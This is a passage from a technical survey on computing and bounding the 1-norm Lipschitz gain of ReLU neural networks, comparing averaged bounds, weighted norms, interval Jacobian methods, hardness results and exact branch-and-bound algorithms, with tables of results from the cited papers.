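The proof also leads to a tighter bound. Pintore and Després take the norm of each term and then average. If we average the matrices first and then take the norm, the result is still an upper bound, and by the triangle inequality it is at most K4. In the example network, |VW| has the rows (0, 2) and (1, 1), and |V|·|W| has the rows (4, 2) and (1, 1). Their average has the rows (2, 2) and (1, 1), and both column sums are 3, which is the true gain. This bound doesn't always equal K, because the entries of one column may attain their largest values under different activation patterns. It also takes less computation for deep networks, because we can use the layer-by-layer sum for K1 with matrices in place of numbers, while K4 has no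 equally obvious shortcut.

| Bound on the example network | Calculation | Value | Certified radius at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| K* | 3 · 3 | 9 | 0.44 |
| K1 | (3 + 9)/2 | 6 | 0.67 |
| K3 | larger of 5 and 3 | 5 | 0.80 |
| Exact 2-norm gain, converted | √2 · √10 | 4.47 | 0.89 |
| K4 | (3 + 5)/2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Matrices averaged before the norm | larger of 3 and 3 | 3 | 1.33 |
| True gain | | 3 | 1.33 |

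K4 is smaller than the converted 2-norm gain, even though the conversion starts from an exact value, so the conversion alone loosens the bound more here than the approximations in K4 do.

### Tests on random networks and on known functions

Pintore and Després first generated 1,000 ReLU networks with random weights, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Each network had 8 inputs, hidden layers of 10 and 6 units, and 3 outputs. At this size they could compute K by trying every pattern. They divided each bound by K*:

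| Share of K* | Smallest | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| K4 | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| K1 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| K3 | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.80 |

On average, K4 was about twice K, while K* was about seven times K. The formula behind SeqLip averaged 0.33, a little worse than K4, although its smallest value was marginally lower than K4's.

These numbers are for the ∞-norm, but they carry over to the 1-norm because a matrix's ∞-norm equals the 1-norm of its transpose. If we transpose all the weight matrices and reverse their order, we get random networks with 3 inputs, hidden layers of 6 and 10 units, and 8 outputs. For those networks, K, K*, K1, K3 and K4 in the 1-norm equal the values reported for the ∞-norm.

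The second test uses networks that approximate x² for x between 0 and 1. They are built from the hat function g, which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2 and then falls back to 0. Applying g repeatedly gives zigzags with more and more teeth. Subtracting 1/4 of the first zigzag from x, then 1/16 of the second, and so on, approximates x² more and more closely. Each additional hidden layer adds one zigzag, and the true gain with ℓ hidden layers is 2 − 1/2^ℓ.

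| Hidden layers | True gain | K* | K1 | K3 | K4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 9 | 3.53 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 33 | 6.92 | 4 | 1.875 |
| 6 | 1.984 | 2,049 | 66.0 | 7 | 1.984 |

K4 is exact in every row, while K* is about 1,000 times too large with six hidden layers. The values of K* and K1 again match those computed in the ∞-norm. In the 1-norm, the same weights give K* = 5 with one hidden layer. K3 and K4 each have the same value in both norms, because these networks have one input and one output, so every norm in the two formulas is the absolute value of a single number. K4 is therefore exact in the 1-norm too.

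The bounds depend on how the weights represent the hat function. The table uses g(x) = 1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x). Pintore and Després also tried g(x) = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2), which is the same function on [0, 1]. With these weights, K4 grew linearly with depth and all the other bounds grew exponentially.

With one hidden layer, the second version gives K4 = 2, while the true gain is 1.5. K is also 2, so the whole error comes from a combination of slopes that no input produces. To reach 2, the unit that receives 4x − 2 must be on while the unit that receives 2x is off. But 4x − 2 is positive only when x is above 1/2, where 2x is also positive. No bound that allows every combination of slopes can avoid this error.

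For a harder third test, Pintore and Després built networks that approximate the product xy for x and y between −1 and 1, using small pyramid-shaped functions on a grid of triangles. All the bounds they could compute, including K4, grew exponentially with the number of layers. The function xy has a 1-norm gain of 1 on this square, and the slopes of the networks approach those of xy as the number of layers increases, so nearly all of the growth is overestimation. A more symmetric construction of the pyramids gave smaller bounds, even though it needed hidden layers of up to 42 units instead of 33.

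### Convolution and max-pooling

A convolutional layer slides a small set of weights across an image. This operation is linear, so it can be written as a weight matrix. Average-pooling, which replaces each patch of values with its mean, is also linear, so the formulas apply to both without change. Max-pooling keeps the largest value in each patch, which is not linear.

Pintore and Després handle max-pooling in two ways. In the explicit approach, they write the larger of two values as

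max(a, b) = ½(a + b) + ½z(a − b),

where z is 1 or −1. This has the same form as the averaged slope of a ReLU, with a fixed part and a part that depends on the input. In the 1-norm, a + b and a − b both have a gain of 1, so the bound is ½ + ½ = 1, which is the true gain of the maximum. In the ∞-norm both have a gain of 2, so the bound is twice the true gain. For the maximum of n values, computed by adding one value at a time, the bound is still 1 in the 1-norm but 2^(n−1) in the ∞-norm. For a 2 × 2 patch, they first take the maximum along the rows and then along the columns, which adds an extra layer to the calculation.

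The implicit approach treats the whole patch at once. The maximum is half the sum of all values, plus half the difference between the largest value and the sum of the others. The coefficients in that difference are always 1 or −1, and only their signs depend on which value is largest. Taking absolute values removes this dependence, so the formulas for K3 and K4 still work.

They tested both approaches on small classifiers for MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Model A has a convolution with 5 filters, average-pooling, a convolution with 10 filters, max-pooling and two ordinary layers with 20 and 10 units. Model B replaces the average-pooling with max-pooling. Model C doubles the numbers of filters and inner units of model B. The implicit approach gave these bounds in the 1-norm:

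| Model | K* | K1 | K3 | K4 | K4, weight penalty 0.001 | K4, weight penalty 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,172 | 406 | 802 | 235 | 93 | 27 |
| B | 8,916 | 1,759 | 3,190 | 995 | 361 | 102 |
| C | 13,480 | 2,488 | 3,790 | 1,216 | 422 | 123 |

The weight penalty adds a term to the training loss that grows with the squared weights. Without it, K4 is 9 to 11 times smaller than K*. The stronger penalty lowers K4 by a further factor of 9 to 10, while test accuracy falls from 97–98% to 95–97%. For these models, training with the stronger penalty lowers the bound about as much as replacing K* with K4.

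Even the smallest value certifies only a small radius. If the top score leads by 10, a gain of 27 gives a radius of 0.37. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, so this is less than the change that turns one pixel from black to white. Pintore and Després do not report the true gains of these models, so it is unclear how much of this weakness comes from the bound and how much from the networks.

The classifiers end with a softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Pintore and Després count its gain as 1, but Luo and colleagues show that its 2-norm gain is 1/2. The 1-norm gain is also 1/2, because column j of its Jacobian has an absolute sum of 2p_j(1 − p_j), which is at most 1/2, where p_j is the j-th probability. We can therefore halve every number in the table to bound changes in the probabilities.

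The explicit approach gave much larger bounds than the implicit one. For model A without a penalty, K4 was 31,190 instead of 235. Pintore and Després conclude that the implicit approach is sharper in the cases they tested, but the code for the explicit approach appears to contain an error. In the ∞-norm, the explicit K* is 2,500 times the implicit one for model B and 40,000 times for model C, whatever the penalty. These factors are the squares of the products of the numbers of filters, 5 · 10 and 10 · 20. Max-pooling works on each filter's output separately, so the number of filters should not affect its norm. For a 2 × 2 patch, the two formulas give the same K* in the ∞-norm.

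### Weighting the hidden units

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) reduces the mismatch between layers in another way, by giving each hidden unit a positive weight w_i and measuring changes in a layer with the weighted 1-norm Σ w_i|x_i|. A unit with little influence on the output gets a small weight, so a change in it counts for less. A ReLU acts on each unit separately and cannot increase any of the changes, so its gain is still at most 1.

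They choose the weights by working backwards from the output. For the example network:

1. Give both outputs a weight of 1, since we want a bound in the ordinary 1-norm.
2. Compute the column sums of |V|, which are 1 and 3. A change of 1 in the first hidden unit changes the outputs by a total of at most 1, and a change of 1 in the second by at most 3. The hidden units therefore get the weights (1, 3).
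3. Multiply the rows of |W| by these weights and add up each column. The first input gets 1 · 2 + 3 · 1 = 5 and the second gets 1 · 0 + 3 · 1 = 3.

The largest input weight, 5, bounds the gain. It equals K3 because the backward steps multiply a row of ones by |V| and then by |W|, which is the efficient way to compute K3. The same holds for any number of layers.

Badings and colleagues rescale the weights so that the largest in each layer is 1. In the example, they factor 3 out of the hidden weights, leaving (1/3, 1), and 5/3 out of the input weights, leaving (1, 3/5). The product of the two factors is again 5. They prove that no other choice of hidden weights gives a smaller product of weighted norms, so K3 is the best bound that weighting alone can give.

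The weights provide more information than the single number 5. They prove that

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖_1 ≤ 5|x_1 − x′_1| + 3|x_2 − x′_2|.

At (1, 1), where the margin is 4, this allows any change below 4/3 in the second input alone. Without the separate weights, the bound of 5 would allow only changes below 4/5.

Badings and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that has one output, no biases and weight matrices A_1, with rows (4, −1) and (−1, 1), and A_2 = (1, 2). The product of the ordinary norms is 5 · 2 = 10, and using weighted norms lowers it to 3 · 2 = 6. They then combine the weighted norms with the averaging of Combettes and Pesquet, which gives (2 + 6)/2 = 4, compared with (2 + 10)/2 = 6 for averaging alone. The true gain is also 4, as the slope with respect to the first input at (1, 0) shows.

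In the running example, the combined bound depends on the input weights. With the computed weights (1, 3/5), the weighted norm of VW is 5, because we divide the second column sum, 3, by 3/5. The combined bound is then (5 + 5)/2 = 5, so averaging doesn't improve the bound. If we give both inputs a weight of 1 and keep the hidden weights, the norm of VW is 3 and the combined bound is (3 + 5)/2 = 4, the same as K4. Equal input weights are never worse for bounding the gain in the ordinary 1-norm.

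K4 is never larger than the combined bound, however many layers the network has. The combined bound multiplies the weighted norms of the blocks, whereas K4, which needs no norm weights, multiplies the blocks in absolute value and takes one norm at the end. With several hidden layers, the combined bound has to use the same norm weights for all its terms, although the best weights may differ between terms.

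### What tighter gains achieve in practice

Badings and colleagues wanted a fast bound for verifying neural network controllers. They try to prove that a system with random disturbances has probability at least ρ of reaching a target without first entering an unsafe region, from every permitted starting state.

The proof uses a second neural network, the certificate, which assigns a non-negative number to every state. This number must be at most 1 at the starting states and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in the unsafe region, and it must fall on average at every step until the system reaches the target. Since the average starts at 1 or less and never rises, the chance of ever reaching 1/(1 − ρ) is at most 1 − ρ.

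A computer can check the average fall only at a finite grid of states, and the 1-norm gain covers the states in between. Let L_C, L_S and L_P be gain bounds for the certificate, the system's dynamics and the controller. Within a 1-norm distance τ of a grid state, the average value after the next step can differ by at most

τ · L_C · L_S · (L_P + 1).

The check at each grid state must leave a safety margin of this size. Halving the product of gains allows twice the grid spacing, so the grid needs a quarter as many states in two dimensions and an eighth as many in three.

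The bound must be quick to compute because the method alternates between training the two networks and checking them. In the experiments, both networks had three hidden layers of 128 units. The combined bound took 0.2 seconds to compute, or 0.0002 seconds once the code was compiled. LipBaB, a solver that keeps improving its bound until it reaches the exact gain, took 0.5 seconds to return its first bound, which was on average 40% larger than the combined bound. It usually took more than 100 seconds to improve on the combined bound. A typical problem needed 3 to 10 rounds of checking at about 20 seconds each, so waiting for LipBaB could take more time than its tighter bound would save.

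But a tighter calculation cannot help if the true gain is large. For ρ = 99.9999%, the certificate has to rise from at most 1 at the starting states to at least 1,000,000 in the unsafe region. If the starting states and the unsafe region are close together, the certificate's true gain is very large. Badings and colleagues therefore train the network to output the logarithm of the certificate, which only has to rise from 0 to ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8.

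They tested the two improvements separately and together on four problems with two-dimensional states. The table gives the highest ρ at which at least 8 of 10 runs succeeded within 30 minutes, with average times for the highest level tested:

| Problem | Neither | Tighter gains only | Logarithm only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 99.9% | 99.99% | 99.9999% (51 s) | 99.9999% (42 s) |
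| Linear system, harder layout | none | none | 99% | 99.9999% (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 80% | 90% | 99.9999% (218 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 80% | 99% | 99.9999% (227 s) | 99.9999% (137 s) |

The logarithm accounts for most of the increase in ρ. Tighter gains alone never raised ρ to 99.9999%. Adding them to the logarithm cut the running time by about 40% on the pendulum and collision problems, and raised ρ from 99% to 99.9999% on the harder layout. On the easier linear system, the time saved was small compared with the variation between runs.

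The benefit was larger in three dimensions, as expected from the argument about grid sizes. On a three-dimensional version of the linear system, tighter gains reduced verification time at 99.9999% from 1,197 to 454 seconds. On a robot moving in a plane, only the two improvements together succeeded, and they reached 99.99% but not 99.9999%. In a preliminary four-dimensional test, the combination verified up to 99.99% within 90 minutes in 5 of 10 runs.

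All these guarantees apply to a mathematical model of the system with known random disturbances. They apply to the final controller but not necessarily to the original one, because training adjusts the controller along with the certificate.

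## Bounds over a region, exact computation and its cost

On an open convex region, the 1-norm gain of a ReLU network is the largest matrix 1-norm of its Jacobian there. The bounds in the previous section allow every combination of slopes, including combinations that no input produces. Ruling out some of these impossible combinations can give a smaller bound, and ruling out all of them gives the exact gain.

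### Listing the activation patterns

The example network has two hidden units and therefore four activation patterns. Each pattern occurs in one wedge of the plane:

| Units that are on | Where | Rows of the Jacobian | Column sums | Matrix 1-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | x_1 > 0, x_1 + x_2 > 0 | (0, −2), (1, 1) | 1, 3 | 3 |
| Second only | x_1 < 0, x_1 + x_2 > 0 | (−2, −2), (1, 1) | 3, 3 | 3 |
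| First only | x_1 > 0, x_1 + x_2 < 0 | (2, 0), (0, 0) | 2, 0 | 2 |
| Neither | x_1 < 0, x_1 + x_2 < 0 | (0, 0), (0, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 |

The largest norm is 3, so the global gain is 3. Near (1, −2), only the first unit is on, so the local gain is 2.

A network with n hidden units has 2^n combinations of on and off, but usually far fewer of them occur. In a network with one hidden layer and no biases, each unit switches along a hyperplane through the origin, which is a line if there are two inputs. As Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana (2026), in *Convex Networks Remain Hard to Certify*, recall, n hyperplanes divide a space of d inputs into at most

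2·[C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1)]

regions, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. For 100 units and 2 inputs, that makes 200 regions. For 100 units and 10 inputs, it makes almost 4 trillion, so listing the patterns is practical only for very few inputs.

### Bounding the Jacobian over a region

A cheaper method treats a whole region at once. For a box with centre c and half-widths r, it has four steps:

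1. Bound the input of every unit. The values Wx + b that enter the first hidden layer lie within |W|r of Wc + b. Applying ReLU to both ends of each range gives the ranges of the layer's outputs, from which we compute the next layer's ranges in the same way.
2. Fix the units that cannot switch. A unit whose range is entirely positive is always on, and one whose range is entirely negative is always off. The others are undecided.
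3. Bound every entry of the Jacobian. Multiply out the weight matrices and slopes, using 1 for a unit that is always on, 0 for one that is always off and the interval [0, 1] for an undecided one. Each entry of the result is an interval.
4. Replace each interval by its largest absolute value and take the largest column sum.

Weng and colleagues published this kind of bound for ReLU networks in 2018 under the name FastLip. Steps 1 to 3 don't depend on the norm. Replacing each entry of a matrix with an upper bound on its absolute value never lowers the matrix's p-norm, so the same matrix of upper bounds gives a bound in any p-norm.

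In the example network, over the box of half-width 0.4 around (1, −2), the first unit's input lies between 1.2 and 2.8 and the second's between −1.8 and −0.2. Neither unit can switch, so the Jacobian is constant and the bound is exactly 2. With a half-width of 0.6, the second unit's input lies between −2.2 and 0.2, so the unit can be on or off. The Jacobian then has the rows ([0, 2], [−2, 0]) and ([0, 1], [0, 1]). The largest absolute values of the entries sum to 3 in each column, so the bound is 3. This again equals the true local gain, because the second unit is on near the corner (1.6, −1.4).

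The shape of the region matters when the perturbation budget is in the 1-norm. Over a 1-norm ball of radius r, the input of a first-layer unit with weights w can move in either direction by up to r times the largest absolute weight in w, since the whole change can fall on one coordinate. For the ball of radius 1 around (1, −2), the first unit's input ranges from 0 to 4 and the second's from −2 to 0. Neither unit can switch inside the open ball, so the method gives the gain of 2 and the certified radius of 1 found earlier. No box centred at that point certifies as large a radius. A box with a half-width of at most 0.5 has a gain of 2 but contains only balls of radius 0.5 or less. Any larger box has a gain of 3, which certifies a radius of at most 2/3, no better than the global gain.

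The interval bound can be loose for two reasons. First, different entries of a column may reach their largest values under different patterns. In the box of half-width 0.6, the bound for the first column is 3, but its actual sum is either 2 or 1, depending on the second unit. This error doesn't affect the overall bound in this example because the other column determines it.

The second reason is that interval arithmetic treats values as independent even when they depend on the same inputs. In the box of half-width 0.4 around (1, 1), both hidden units of the example network range from 1.2 to 2.8. Suppose that the first output, which is the first hidden value minus twice the second, feeds another ReLU. Interval arithmetic gives this output a range of −4.4 to 0.4, so it classes the new unit as undecided. But both hidden units are on throughout the box, so the output is −2x_2, which lies between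 −2.8 and −1.2, and the new unit is off throughout the box.

Bhowmick and colleagues reduce this second error by carrying the formula −2x_2 forward instead of the range. The output of an undecided unit is not a linear function of the inputs, so they introduce a new variable for it, with its own range, and use this variable in the formulas that follow.

Other researchers tightened the Jacobian intervals. In *RecurJac* (2018), Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh bound each entry recursively and keep more of the cancellation between paths wherever the sign of an intermediate derivative is known. Their method also handles activations other than ReLU, and the column sums of its entrywise bounds give a 1-norm bound. Shi and colleagues (2022) treat the backward computation of the Jacobian as a second network and bound its products by linear functions instead of constants. They also split undecided units into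 an on case and an off case. Their method scales to much larger networks than exact computation, but they developed it for the ∞-norm.

### Why exact computation is hard

Two separate difficulties stand in the way of an exact gain. We have to find the worst pattern among exponentially many, and we have to know whether any input produces it. The first difficulty disappears for a network with one hidden layer and one output. Its derivative with respect to input j is

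Σ_i v_i W_ij d_i,

where v_i is the output weight of hidden unit i and d_i is 1 if that unit is on and 0 if it is off. If every pattern is allowed, the sum is largest when exactly the units with positive products v_i W_ij are on, and smallest when exactly those with negative products are on. With one output, the 1-norm gain is the largest absolute derivative. So for each input we add up the positive products and the negative products separately, keep the larger total in absolute value, and then take the maximum over all inputs.

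For the first output of the example network, the products are 2 and −2 for the first input and 0 and −2 for the second. The formula gives 2, which is the exact gain of that output because all four patterns occur, as they always do when the rows of W are linearly independent. With more hidden units than inputs, some patterns may not occur, and the formula then gives only an upper bound.

With several outputs, the column for input j has the 1-norm

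‖V·diag(W_j)·d‖_1,

where W_j is column j of W and d is the vector of zeros and ones. A pattern that makes one output change quickly may make another change slowly, so we can no longer decide about each unit on its own. Write M for V·diag(W_j). The largest value of ‖Md‖_1 lies between one and two times the cut norm of M, which is the largest absolute sum of entries we can get by choosing some of the rows and some of the columns. Computing the cut norm exactly is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it in polynomial time.

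The problem is manageable when the network has few outputs. The 1-norm of a vector is the largest sum we can get by giving each entry a plus or minus sign. Once the signs are fixed, we can again decide about each unit separately. With 10 outputs, there are 1,024 choices of signs for each input, however many hidden units the network has.

With a second hidden layer, the cut norm appears again even if the network has only one output. If the 0/1 vectors d and e record which units are on in the second and first hidden layers, the derivative with respect to one input has the form dᵀMe, where each entry of M is the product of the weights along one path. The largest absolute value of dᵀMe over all d and e is the cut norm of M.

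These arguments allow every pattern, whereas the true gain depends only on the patterns that inputs can produce. Jordan and Dimakis prove that the true gain is hard to approximate for ReLU networks with one output, over the whole input space. They assume the exponential time hypothesis, which states that a standard logic problem (3SAT) has no algorithm faster than exponential. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the gain of a network with d inputs to within a factor of order d^(1−c), for any constant c above 0. The result covers both the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, and the proof uses networks with two hidden layers and biases.

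The proof turns a graph into a network whose gain determines the size of the graph's largest independent set, a set of vertices with no edge between any two of them. Even approximating this size is known to be hard. Each vertex gets one input, which the first hidden layer limits to the range from −1 to 1 with the formula ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1. A result near 1 means that the vertex is in the set. The second layer has one unit per vertex, which is on only if its vertex is in the set and all the neighbouring vertices are out of it. The vertices whose units are on therefore form an independent set.

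For the 1-norm, Jordan and Dimakis add one more input that feeds every unit in the second layer. They choose the weights so that each active unit adds 1/2 to the derivative with respect to this input. The gain is then half the size of the largest independent set.

This construction also shows that interval arithmetic can overestimate the gain by a factor of n. In a graph where an edge joins every pair of its n vertices, the largest independent set has one member, so the gain is 1/2. Interval arithmetic over all inputs treats all n units as possibly on at once and gives n/2. The theorem is about the worst case and does not rule out fast, accurate bounds for the networks that people train in practice.

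Having few inputs makes exact computation easier, because a network with one hidden layer then has a polynomial number of regions. But the power in that polynomial grows with the number of inputs. Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana studied whether the growth is avoidable for a very simple kind of network,

f(x) = Σ_r ReLU(a_r · x),

with one hidden layer, no biases and output weights that all equal 1. Such a network is input-convex, meaning that its output is a convex function of its input, so minimising the output is easy.

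For the 2-norm, Dewasurendra and Jayawardhana prove that deciding whether the gain reaches a given threshold is NP-complete and also W[1]-hard in the number of inputs d. Under a standard complexity-theory assumption, W[1]-hardness rules out any algorithm whose running time is some function of d multiplied by a fixed power of the problem size. The result holds even if all weights are integers and each hidden unit has at most nine non-zero weights. Given an error tolerance ε, known algorithms approximate the 2-norm gain to within a factor of 1 + ε in time that grows like (1/ε)^O(d). The same proof shows that no deterministic algorithm can reduce this growth to a power of 1/ε that doesn't depend on d.

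The 1-norm gain of these networks is easy to compute. Far out along the positive axis of input j, units with a positive weight for that input are on and units with a negative weight are off, so the derivative with respect to that input is the sum of the positive weights. Far out along the negative axis, it is the sum of the negative weights. The closed formula for one hidden layer and one output is therefore exact here, even if many activation patterns never occur. For example, ReLU(2x_1) + ReLU(x_1 + x_2) has column sums of 3 and 1, so its 1-norm gain is 3. The result of Jordan and Dimakis is thus an obstacle to 1-norm certification, but the 2026 result is not.

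### Mixed-integer programming

Three published algorithms compute exact gains: LipMIP by Jordan and Dimakis, LipBaB by Bhowmick and colleagues, and a generalisation of LipBaB by Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*. They accept different networks and norms:

| | LipMIP | LipBaB | ExLipBaB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | ReLU | ReLU | any continuous piecewise linear function |
| Norms | 1 and ∞, with extensions | any p-norm | any p-norm, possibly different for input and output |
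| Region | bounded, with flat sides | box or all inputs | any convex region with flat sides, or all inputs |
| Published 1-norm results | networks with one output | four networks with three outputs | a repeat of LipBaB's four networks |

LipMIP describes the network and its Jacobian by linear inequalities in which some unknowns may only be 0 or 1. It first computes ranges for all units by interval arithmetic. An undecided unit, whose input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, gets an unknown a that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The inequalities

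l·(1 − a) ≤ z ≤ u·a

link the two, since a = 1 forces z to be at least 0 and a = 0 forces it to be at most 0. The inequalities that Jordan and Dimakis print for this purpose contain a slip. For z = −0.5 they allow neither value of a, so they would exclude valid inputs.

The Jacobian contains products of a with another unknown t. If t lies between l′ ≤ 0 and u′ ≥ 0, four linear inequalities replace the product y = a·t:

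l′·a ≤ y ≤ u′·a and t − u′·(1 − a) ≤ y ≤ t − l′·(1 − a).

The second pair forces y = t when a = 1, and the first pair forces y = 0 when a = 0. The same technique expresses the absolute values and maxima in the norm. To handle several outputs measured in the 1-norm, LipMIP multiplies each output by an unknown weight between −1 and 1, adds the results, and maximises over these weights as well.

A standard solver then searches for the largest norm. Letting every a take any value between 0 and 1 turns the problem into a linear programme, which is easy to solve and whose maximum is an upper bound on the largest norm. The solver splits the problem into two cases, a = 0 and a = 1, for one unit at a time, and discards any case whose upper bound is no larger than the largest norm found so far. The search ends when no remaining case can improve on that norm. Stopping earlier still leaves a valid upper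 bound.

Jordan and Dimakis used the exact values to measure the errors of other methods. For the 1-norm, they tested random networks with layers of 16, 16, 16 and 2 units on the box where all inputs lie between 0 and 1. They also tested a network with layers of 784, 20, 20, 20 and 2 units that distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens, on 1-norm balls of radius 0.1:

| Method | Error, random networks | Error, ones and sevens |
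|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at 1,000 random points | −30% | −44% |
| CLEVER | −13% | −38% |
| FastLip | +168% | +43% |
| LipMIP with every a relaxed | +168% | +43% |
| SeqLip, as reported | +773% | +16,560% |
| SeqLip, without the extra factor | +118% | +495% |
| LipSDP, as reported | +560% | +16,147% |
| LipSDP, without the extra factor | +65% | +480% |

The exact computation took 19 seconds on average for the random networks and 5 seconds for the digit classifier, while FastLip took about a thousandth of a second. The relaxed version of LipMIP improved on FastLip in the ∞-norm but not in the 1-norm. The two sampling methods gave values below the true gain, so neither can be used for a certificate.

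The "extra factor" applies to the last two methods, SeqLip and LipSDP (a semidefinite method covered in the next section), which both estimate a 2-norm gain. Jordan and Dimakis multiply that estimate by the square root of the number of inputs, a factor of 4 for the random networks and 28 for the digit classifier. The ∞-norm requires this conversion, but the 1-norm does not. The 2-norm of an input change never exceeds its 1-norm, so for one output a bound on the 2-norm gain is also a bound on the 1-norm gain. Without the factor, LipSDP is more accurate than FastLip on the random networks but still much less accurate on the digit classifier, partly because LipSDP bounds the gain over all inputs and FastLip only over the small ball.

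In another test on random networks, LipMIP took 133 seconds on average to prove a bound within a factor of two of the best value it had found, and 363 seconds to finish. On trained networks, these times were 15 and 60 seconds. Stopping early can therefore save most of the running time if a factor of two is acceptable.

Exact values can also correct conclusions drawn from bounds. Pintore and Després found that a penalty on the squared weights lowers their bounds on digit classifiers. Jordan and Dimakis trained a small network on artificial data with two inputs, and found that a mild penalty of this kind produced a higher true ∞-norm gain than no penalty. The two experiments used different networks, norms and penalties, so they don't contradict each other. But a smaller bound after training does not prove that the gain itself fell.

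### Branch and bound on the input space

LipBaB splits the input region directly instead of passing inequalities to a general solver. It starts with one box, finds the undecided units by carrying formulas forward, and computes the interval bound on the Jacobian. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Take the region with the largest upper bound and choose an undecided unit in the first layer that has one. All earlier layers behave linearly on this region, so the unit's input is a linear function of the network's input.
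2. Cut the region along the hyperplane where this function is zero. The unit is on in one part and off in the other.
3. In each part, check whether other units have also stopped being undecided. A linear programme tests whether any input in the part can still switch a unit on or off.
4. Compute a new interval bound for each part. If no undecided units remain, the Jacobian is constant and its norm is exact, so it is also a lower bound on the gain of the whole region.

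The algorithm stops when the largest upper bound equals the largest lower bound. A user who accepts a bound up to k times the true gain can stop it once the ratio of upper to lower falls to k.

For the example network over all inputs, the first interval bound is 3. Cutting along x_1 = 0 gives two half-planes, each with a bound of 3. Cutting the half-plane x_1 > 0 along x_1 + x_2 = 0 gives two wedges, and the exact norm on the wedge where both units are on is 3. The upper and lower bounds now agree, so the algorithm stops without cutting the other half-plane. It has handled five regions: the whole plane, the two half-planes and the two wedges.

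With p linear regions, the total cannot exceed 2p − 1, because every cut produces two non-empty parts and a linear region needs no further cut. In the example, p is 4, so the limit is 7. For larger networks, p can grow exponentially, so the limit guarantees only that the algorithm finishes.

Bhowmick and colleagues report these 1-norm results for a network trained on the Iris flower data, with inputs between 0 and 1, and three networks trained on artificial data, with inputs between 0 and 0.1:

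| Layer sizes | First bound | Exact gain | Time to the exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 5, 5, 3 | 8.8 | 6.0 | 0.11 s |
| 10, 15, 10, 3 | 15.1 | 10.4 | 0.25 s |
| 10, 20, 15, 10, 3 | 101.7 | 48.0 | 3.1 s |
| 10, 30, 30, 30, 3 | 131.7 | 19.4 | 56 s |

The first bound for the largest network is almost seven times the true gain, even though the region is small. LipBaB lowered it to 33.9 in 9 seconds and to 25.9 in 22 seconds. The remaining improvement took more than half of the total time. On the same network, the computation took 79 seconds for the 2-norm and 60 seconds for the ∞-norm, so the choice of norm affects the time less than the number of regions does.

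Bhowmick and colleagues point out that a solver may accept a pattern that no input produces, because the linear programmes have a small numerical tolerance. The reported gain can then be slightly too large, but they expect this only in very rare cases.

### Other piecewise linear activations

Splittgerber extends the method to networks with any continuous piecewise linear activation. Examples are max-pooling, the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope instead of replacing them with zero, and MaxMin, which takes values in pairs and outputs the larger followed by the smaller. MaxMin only reorders its inputs on each linear region, so its gain is 1 in every p-norm.

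For every activation, the algorithm needs a list of flat-sided regions and the linear formula that applies on each. A unit is undecided if at least two different formulas are possible for it within the current input region. ExLipBaB splits the region into one part for each possible formula and discards the empty parts, whereas LipBaB splits it into just an on part and an off part.

The first interval bound can be loose for MaxMin. If either value in a pair could be the larger, each output's slope with respect to each value could be 0 or 1. Interval arithmetic therefore uses a 2×2 block of [0, 1] intervals, whose largest column sum is 2, although the pair's true 1-norm gain is 1. The same problem appears in Splittgerber's 2-norm results. For a network with layers of 11, 24, 24 and 1 units, the first bound was 25.3, while the product of the layer norms was 6.1 and the exact gain was 4.23.

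As a check, Splittgerber recomputed the gains of LipBaB's four networks and matched the published values to more than ten decimal places in the 1-norm, the 2-norm and the ∞-norm. All the other experiments use the 2-norm. The following times are for gains over all possible inputs, on networks trained to predict the age of abalone, the quality of wine and the demand for rental bikes:

| Data | Layer sizes | Time with ReLU | Time with MaxMin |
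|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 11, 12, 12, 1 | 37 s | 2.4 s |
| Abalone | 9, 16, 16, 1 | 21 s | 358 s |
| Wine | 11, 24, 24, 1 | unfinished after 12 hours | 377 s |
| Bikes | 13, 20, 16, 8, 3 | 10.9 hours | unfinished after 24 hours |

Neither activation is consistently faster. The smaller wine network takes longer than the abalone network with ReLU but far less time with MaxMin, so layer sizes alone don't predict running time well. An unfinished run still gives an upper and a lower bound.

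Splittgerber also tried to save work by starting with a better lower bound, computed from the Jacobian at 5 million grid points. On the small wine network with ReLU, this greatly reduced the number of regions the algorithm had to keep in memory, but not the number of rounds it needed. The algorithm always works on the region with the largest upper bound, so it has to refine every region whose upper bound exceeds the true gain, however good the lower bound is.

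Restricting the inputs saved much more time. For the larger wine network with MaxMin, Splittgerber varied the half-width of a box centred at zero:

| Half-width of the box | Exact 2-norm gain | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.32 | 5.1 s |
| 0.2 | 3.61 | 40 s |
| 0.4 | 4.12 | 136 s |
| 1 | 4.23 | 365 s |
| All inputs | 4.23 | 377 s |

In the smallest box, the gain is 22% lower than the global one and takes about 1/70 of the time to compute. A local gain suits robustness certificates, which only need a gain for the neighbourhood of one input, but each new input requires its own computation. A global gain is computed once and covers every input.

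Every network with a published exact gain has at most a few dozen units per hidden layer. Splittgerber expects branch and bound to work only for the smallest convolutional networks unless future algorithms use their special structure.

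## Computing γ with a semidefinite programme

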